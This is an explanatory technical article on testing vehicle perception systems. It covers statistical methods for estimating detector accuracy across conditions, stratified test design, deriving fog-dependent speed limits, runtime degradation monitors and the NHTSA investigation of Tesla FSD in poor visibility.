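In *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi (2021) used Gaussian processes to link the cells. On four real classifiers, the squared error of their estimates, averaged over cells, was 80% lower than with existing methods. A plain version of the model was dangerous because it gave similar uncertainty to cells whose numbers of images differed by orders of magnitude, so they had to add a correction. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and Dudík (2024) also got considerably more accurate estimates than by measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

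All these methods assume that detection probability varies smoothly, so results in one cell help predict those in neighbouring cells. A learned detector may break this assumption. A statistical model that shares evidence between cells would probably smooth away an isolated failure like the one at 10 metres with 20% occlusion in the map used for adaptive tests. Testers can check the assumption by leaving some cells out of the fit, predicting their detection rates and comparing the predictions with test results. They should choose some of these cells at random, because an isolated failure could be anywhere.

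### Covering or representative test sets

A covering test set gives rare combinations as much attention as common ones. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock argues that results from such a set are not valid statements about quality unless the tester also knows how often each combination occurs. He gives the example of a system that tells cats from dogs, with an accuracy of 95% on cats and 85% on dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is

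(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% ≈ 90.7%

Both testers measured correctly, but neither used the mix of animals that the customer will encounter.

Wiesbrock's remedy is an ontology with probabilities attached. The ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD and their properties, and it divides the ODD into classes much like the cells in the pedestrian table. Developers first state how often each property occurs on its own, using sources such as weather records. They then describe how the properties depend on each other, and an algorithm finds joint probabilities that fit both. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If snow and warmth were independent, 3% of the test scenes would show snow in warm weather. With a rule that excludes this combination, snow occurs only in the cold 40% of scenes, so it snows in one cold scene out of eight.

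The ontology also leads to a stopping rule. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the lower rate that the developer expects, the number of random tests should be at least

n = (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the permitted chances of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. Both are 1.645 if each chance is 5%. With a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, the tester needs about 3,130 images. This is far below 35.8 million because the claim is much weaker: it concerns the average failure rate over the whole ODD, not the rate in every cell. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving software in generated worlds, combines the two concerns. Testing stops only when the interval around the failure rate is narrow, new tests add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and no required category still has a gap.

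*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) compares ways of choosing test images for a classifier of pedestrians' attributes. The classifier's developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Selecting images uniformly across combinations of attributes gave a significantly different figure. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the result closer to 95.5%, and also modelling the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. Wiesbrock and Großmann drew all the test sets from the training data, so the experiment shows that the mix of images changes the measured accuracy, but not that 95.5% is correct for real streets.

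Wiesbrock's largest example is an ontology for self-driving trains. It builds each railway line from three to seven sections with different lengths and curves, and makes long, gentle sections more likely on high-speed lines. Other branches add weather, signals, stations, woods and level crossings. Software then samples complete scenes from the model, such as a train approaching two crossings with a car on each road. Many of the probabilities are placeholders. For instance, signal positions and vehicle speeds have uniform distributions, and cars don't slow down near the crossings. He reports no detector results, so the example shows that such a model can be built but not that it predicts a real failure rate.

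A representative test set contains few images of rare dangerous conditions. If one encounter in a thousand involves dense fog at night, 3,130 representative images will include about three such encounters, and getting 299 would take about 299,000 images. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) therefore recommends that data sets contain more of the higher-risk inputs. Wiesbrock acknowledges that an average can hide a bad result. He describes a system that must miss no more than one person in 100 million and roughly meets this limit on average, but misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. He proposes testing each such group separately, which again requires enough images for every group.

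His objection is sound when someone reports a covering set's raw pass rate as a failure rate. It doesn't apply to using a covering set to find failures, because a bad combination is worth knowing about however rare it is.

### Stratified tests with known weights

One test set can serve both aims if the tester divides the conditions into groups, called strata, and knows how often each occurs. The table compares two sets of 3,000 images for an invented detector.

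| Condition | Share of encounters | True miss rate | Images in a representative set | Images in a stratified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| Night or rain | 9.9% | 5% | 297 | 300 |
| Dense fog at night | 0.1% | 40% | 3 | 300 |

The detector should miss about 159 of the pedestrians in the stratified set, or 5.3%. That is much too high as an estimate for ordinary use, because the set contains so much fog. The correct estimate weights the miss rate p̂ᵢ of each stratum by its share of encounters wᵢ:

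Σ wᵢp̂ᵢ = 0.90 × 1% + 0.099 × 5% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 1.4%

The standard error of this estimate is

√(Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ)

which comes to 0.22 percentage points, the same as for the representative set. For dense fog at night, the standard error falls from 28 points to 2.8. The stratified set thus measures the rare condition ten times as precisely at almost no cost to the overall estimate.

Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest dividing the tests by Neyman allocation, a rule that makes the overall estimate as precise as possible. In its standard form, nᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). Dense fog at night would then get only 13 of the 3,000 images. A tester who also wants to know the miss rate in the fog must first set a minimum number of images for each stratum.

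Strata have to be much broader than cells, since testing 300 images in each of 119,808 cells would again require too many images, about 36 million. The images in each stratum must also be representative of it. If all the images in the "night or rain" stratum showed rain, the weights could not correct for the missing images of dry nights.

### Wrong weights and changing conditions

The weighted estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If dense fog at night made up 1% of encounters instead of 0.1%, and ordinary conditions made up correspondingly less, the true miss rate would be 1.8% instead of 1.4%. At 5%, it would be 3.3%. The tester can calculate these rates without new images because only the mix of conditions has changed. Developers can keep the results for each stratum and recalculate the average for each city or season.

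If conditions change within a stratum, new tests are needed because recalculating is not enough. For example, if the test images showed fog with 50 metres of visibility and the vehicles start to meet fog with only 30 metres, the 40% no longer applies.

Weights that come from a limited number of drives are uncertain, and the final interval should include that uncertainty. Herd and colleagues estimated a detection rate first by pooling all the people in their images, then by combining the conditions using uncertain weights. Both estimates were 65.3%, but their measure of uncertainty was about 21 times higher for the second. Part of the increase came from the weights and part from conditions with few images.

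A stratum with no images limits how low an overall miss rate the tester can claim. If 2% of encounters involve snow and nobody has tested the detector in snow, it might miss everyone there. The tester can't show an overall miss rate below 2%, whatever the other results are.

A developer can avoid weights by showing that the failure rate is below the limit in every stratum. Patel and Jung point out that the average is then below the limit for any mix of conditions, as long as each encounter belongs to exactly one stratum and conditions within the strata stay the same. For a limit of 1%, the test needs at least 299 independent images per stratum. The invented detector would fail this test because it misses 40% of pedestrians in dense fog at night, even though that condition adds only 0.04 percentage points to its average failure rate.

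## Turning a measured boundary into an operating limit

A detector that misses 40% of pedestrians in dense fog at night can still be useful in a car that never drives in those conditions. To keep the car out of them, the developer has to set an operating limit, a rule that the vehicle follows while driving. The developer chooses this limit based on the boundary that testers measured and writes it into the operational design domain (ODD). The limit has to lie inside the boundary and can depend only on conditions that the vehicle can measure.

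### From a fog map to a speed limit

With a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a required detection probability of 0.90, the invented pedestrian detector is reliable out to 40 metres in clear air, and to 30, 20 and 10 metres as visibility (MOR) falls to 75, 50 and 30 metres. The car must be able to stop within these distances. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed, with a one-second reaction time, gives the highest safe speed in km/h for a distance of D metres and friction f:

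s = 125f · (√(0.077 + 0.016·D/f) − 0.278)

The developer then needs margins for several kinds of error, including chance in the test results. If the detector found 95 of 100 pedestrians at 30 metres in the lightest fog, the tester could be 95% confident only that the true rate was above 89.8%, so the cell would narrowly fail. If it found 190 of 200, that lower bound would rise to about 92% and the cell would pass. Suppose the tester used 200 images per cell, so all four distances stay the same.

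The camera sits 2 metres behind the bumper and the car should stop a metre short of the pedestrian, which takes 3 metres off each distance. The car's estimate of visibility may be up to 25% too high, so its reading must be 25% higher than the visibility in the tests. Fog can leave the road damp and the car can't easily measure friction in advance, so the limit uses the wet-road value of 0.25. The table assumes that visibility in the clear-air tests was at least 1,000 metres.

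| Visibility in tests | Usable distance | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road | Visibility the car must measure | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 37 m | 61 km/h | 40 km/h | 1,250 m | 40 km/h |
| 75 m | 27 m | 50 km/h | 33 km/h | 95 m | 30 km/h |
| 50 m | 17 m | 36 km/h | 25 km/h | 65 m | 25 km/h |
| 30 m | 7 m | 19 km/h | 14 km/h | 40 m | 10 km/h |

If the car measures less than 40 metres, it has to stop somewhere safe, because no test supports driving at all.

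Some of these limits are low only because the tests were sparse. A car that measures 900 metres of visibility is limited to 30 km/h because the testers tested no visibilities between 75 and 1,000 metres. In clear air the detector found 96% of pedestrians at 40 metres, the longest distance tested, so tests at longer distances might justify a higher speed. The rule also assumes that detection doesn't dip between the tested visibilities, which is worth checking with some of the extra images.

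### Simplifying an irregular region

Fog gives a regular series of stepped limits, but other maps are harder to simplify. On the map of distance and occlusion used for the adaptive tests, 12 of the 30 cells pass. A rule of the form "up to this distance and this much occlusion" is sound only if every cell it covers passes. The largest sound rule is "up to 50 metres with no occlusion", which keeps five of the 12 passing cells. A rule of "up to 30 metres and 40% occlusion" would keep eight, but it would also include the isolated failure at 10 metres with 20% occlusion. A slower car would still encounter pedestrians at 10 metres, so the developer should try to fix that failure by retraining the model.

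Decision trees can produce more detailed limits, but someone has to check the rules they generate. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used a decision tree to refine the ODD of an automated valet parking system from simulated runs. Some of the rules contradict each other. For the same ranges of light, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is excluded by the first rule and permitted by the second.

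Another pair of rules permits driving in heavier rain only when the fog value is at most 2,615. If this value is visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of conditions, the rules allow the car to drive in heavier rain when fog is thick but not when the air is clearer. A developer can prevent this by requiring that worse visibility never permits a higher speed, and should then test the final rule on new images from just inside each limit.

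### Restricting use, retraining or adding a sensor

A restriction takes effect at once and needs no new model, but it makes the vehicle less useful. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, reports, for example, that Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin now closes at 11 pm, an hour later than before but an hour earlier than at its launch in 2025. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the main problem left to solve was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, gives this as the reason the cars don't yet run all night.

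A closing time is easy to enforce but is a poor stand-in for darkness. It reduces encounters with hard-to-see animals, but in early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 pm, so the cars still drive for more than three hours in the dark.

If people can pick out a grey cat in images where the detector missed it, retraining on such scenes may help. Retraining can also make the model worse in other conditions. For example, training the drone detector on fog made it worse in clear air.

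If nobody can see the cat, the car needs more light or another kind of sensor. Waymo's latest cars carry four lidars and six radars as well as 13 cameras, and Popa notes that the company's fleet operates 24 hours a day. Musk argues that lidar and radar reduce safety because the sensors can disagree. The two companies' operating hours don't settle the argument, because they don't measure how often either car detects an animal. Extra sensors also need their own boundary tests, because conditions such as spray can degrade lidar and cameras together.

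### Conditions the vehicle can and cannot measure

A vehicle can obey a fog limit only if it can tell how thick the fog is. Light is fairly easy to measure with a sensor, and the car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location. In daylight, a camera can estimate visibility by comparing similar objects at two known distances, such as lane markings. Fog leaves only a share e^(−bd) of the difference in brightness between a marking and the road, so if the difference is Δ₁ at distance d₁ and Δ₂ at d₂,

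b = ln(Δ₁/Δ₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the difference is 40 brightness levels at 10 metres and 20 levels at 30 metres, b is 0.035 per metre and the MOR is about 86 metres. If worn paint or noise changes the second reading from 20 to 22, the estimate rises to 100 metres. The speed table includes a 25% margin to allow for errors of this size.

The occluded fraction is different. A car can't measure how much of a pedestrian is hidden if it hasn't detected the pedestrian, and the same goes for the person's posture and clothing. The limit then has to hold for every value that the unmeasured factors might take. If o stands for the conditions the car can measure and u for those it can't, the usable set is

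{o : p(o, u) ≥ r for every u that the ODD allows}

On the occlusion map, the detector is reliable out to 50 metres for fully visible pedestrians but only 30 metres for those who are 40% hidden. If the ODD allows both, the car's operating limit has to be based on 30 metres, and the isolated failure still needs fixing.

This approach does not work for people who are completely hidden, because the model cannot detect them at any distance. The car can instead respond to something it can detect, such as a row of parked vehicles. In the Euro NCAP layout where a child walks out from between parked cars, a car at 30 km/h has about 1.0 second between the child coming into view and the last moment to brake. If the car takes one second to detect the child and apply the brakes, 30 km/h is the highest speed at which it can avoid a collision, with no margin.

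Keeping farther away from the parked cars also helps. At 40 km/h, passing them at 2 metres instead of 1 raises the available time from 0.8 to about 1.6 seconds. But these figures are for a child walking at 5 km/h. If the child runs at 10 km/h, a car passing at 30 km/h and a distance of 1 metre has only about 0.3 seconds. The developer has to decide what child speed to plan for, which a test of the detector can't determine.

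### Tesla's degradation detection

A vehicle can also be designed to detect when its perception is getting worse, without measuring the fog or glare responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires constant supervision. Its degradation detection system is supposed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how FSD handles poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. When it opened, the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

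In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

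Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. By that estimate, the other six would apparently have happened anyway. NHTSA says its concerns apply to the updated system too, and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes therefore can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many others were missed or how often FSD drove safely through similar conditions.

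In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the information needed to set an operating limit. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility it can't recognise. It also asks how much time passes from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, then to the alert, and then to the handover to the driver.

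The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By early December there was no public sign of either. The agency's request still refers to an "alleged defect", and an investigation does not by itself establish a defect.

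The crashes still illustrate a weakness of limits that rely on a system detecting its own degradation. The conditions that make the detector fail can also make the monitor fail. Suppose that in strong glare the detector misses a stopped car in 20% of scenes, and the monitor fails to notice the glare in 10%. Both would fail together in 2% of scenes if the failures were independent, but in 10% if the monitor failed only in scenes where the detector also failed. Testers should therefore measure how often both fail together, and developers have good reason to base the monitor on a different sensor.

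A correct alert can also come too late. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. Slowing down as visibility falls is safer than keeping the same speed until the monitor detects that the cameras have failed.

### Combining uncertainty with measured conditions

A runtime monitor can combine the model's uncertainty with measurements of the surroundings. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this for the parking system with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events, each with a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. They use hazard analysis to choose the conditions, including fog, light, rain and vehicle speed. To estimate the model's uncertainty, they run it repeatedly on the same image with random parts of the model switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. This requires access to the model's internals,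 so a black-box tester would need the supplier's help.

As the car drives, the network takes in the current conditions and calculates a confidence score. As a simplified example, suppose the probability of adequate detection is 0.95 in light fog and 0.60 in dense fog, and the car's sensors indicate a 70% chance that the fog is light. The score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 0.85. If the required score is 0.90, the car should slow down even though the fog is probably light.

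The researchers connected their network to a simulated car in CARLA and showed that it could produce scores as the weather changed. Experts supply the network's initial probabilities, which simulation data can later refine. The researchers report no figures for how well the scores predicted detection errors or whether using them prevented collisions. A script controlled the weather, so the demonstration doesn't show that a real car could measure the conditions accurately enough. The obvious next test is to check, for each kind of weather, whether the detector is right about 90% of the time when the score is 0.90.

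### Retesting after an update

An operating limit applies to one version of the system. How much the developer must test again depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the developer can reuse | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Saved boxes and scores, including low ones | Recalculate the map and the limits |
| Model weights | Test images and labels | Run the detector again, search for new failures, retest the monitor |
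| Camera or its position | Test plan | Make new images and repeat the tests |
| Monitor or driver alerts | Detector's map | Measure missed and late alerts, and drivers' responses |
| Brakes or tyres | Detector's map | Recalculate stopping distances and speed limits |

After retraining, testers can start by retesting the cells that determine the limits. The fog example has four such cells, so testing 200 images of each takes 800 images. An update can also create failures far from the old boundary, so testers also need to test a random sample from the rest of the ODD and run some new adaptive searches.

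Running the old and new versions on the same images reveals changes that an average hides. Suppose each version finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians, but the new one misses 30 whom the old one found. If most of those 30 are crouching, the old limit may no longer be safe for crouching people. Some of the images should be new for each test, because developers who keep tuning a model to the same test set will eventually get good results only on that set.

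Changes outside the detector matter too. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of FSD's degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked for any tests of how this affected drivers. It has also asked whether changes that reduced false braking caused the system to miss more real hazards.

Installing an update doesn't show that it worked. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes Tesla's 2023 recall of about 2 million vehicles over Autopilot, a separate driver assistance system. Tesla issued the fix as a software update, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later, after crashes in cars that already had it. In the FSD case, the agency said in March 2026 that it didn't know which vehicles had the updated degradation detection system. A developer therefore needs to record which version each car runs and apply the limits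 measured for that version.
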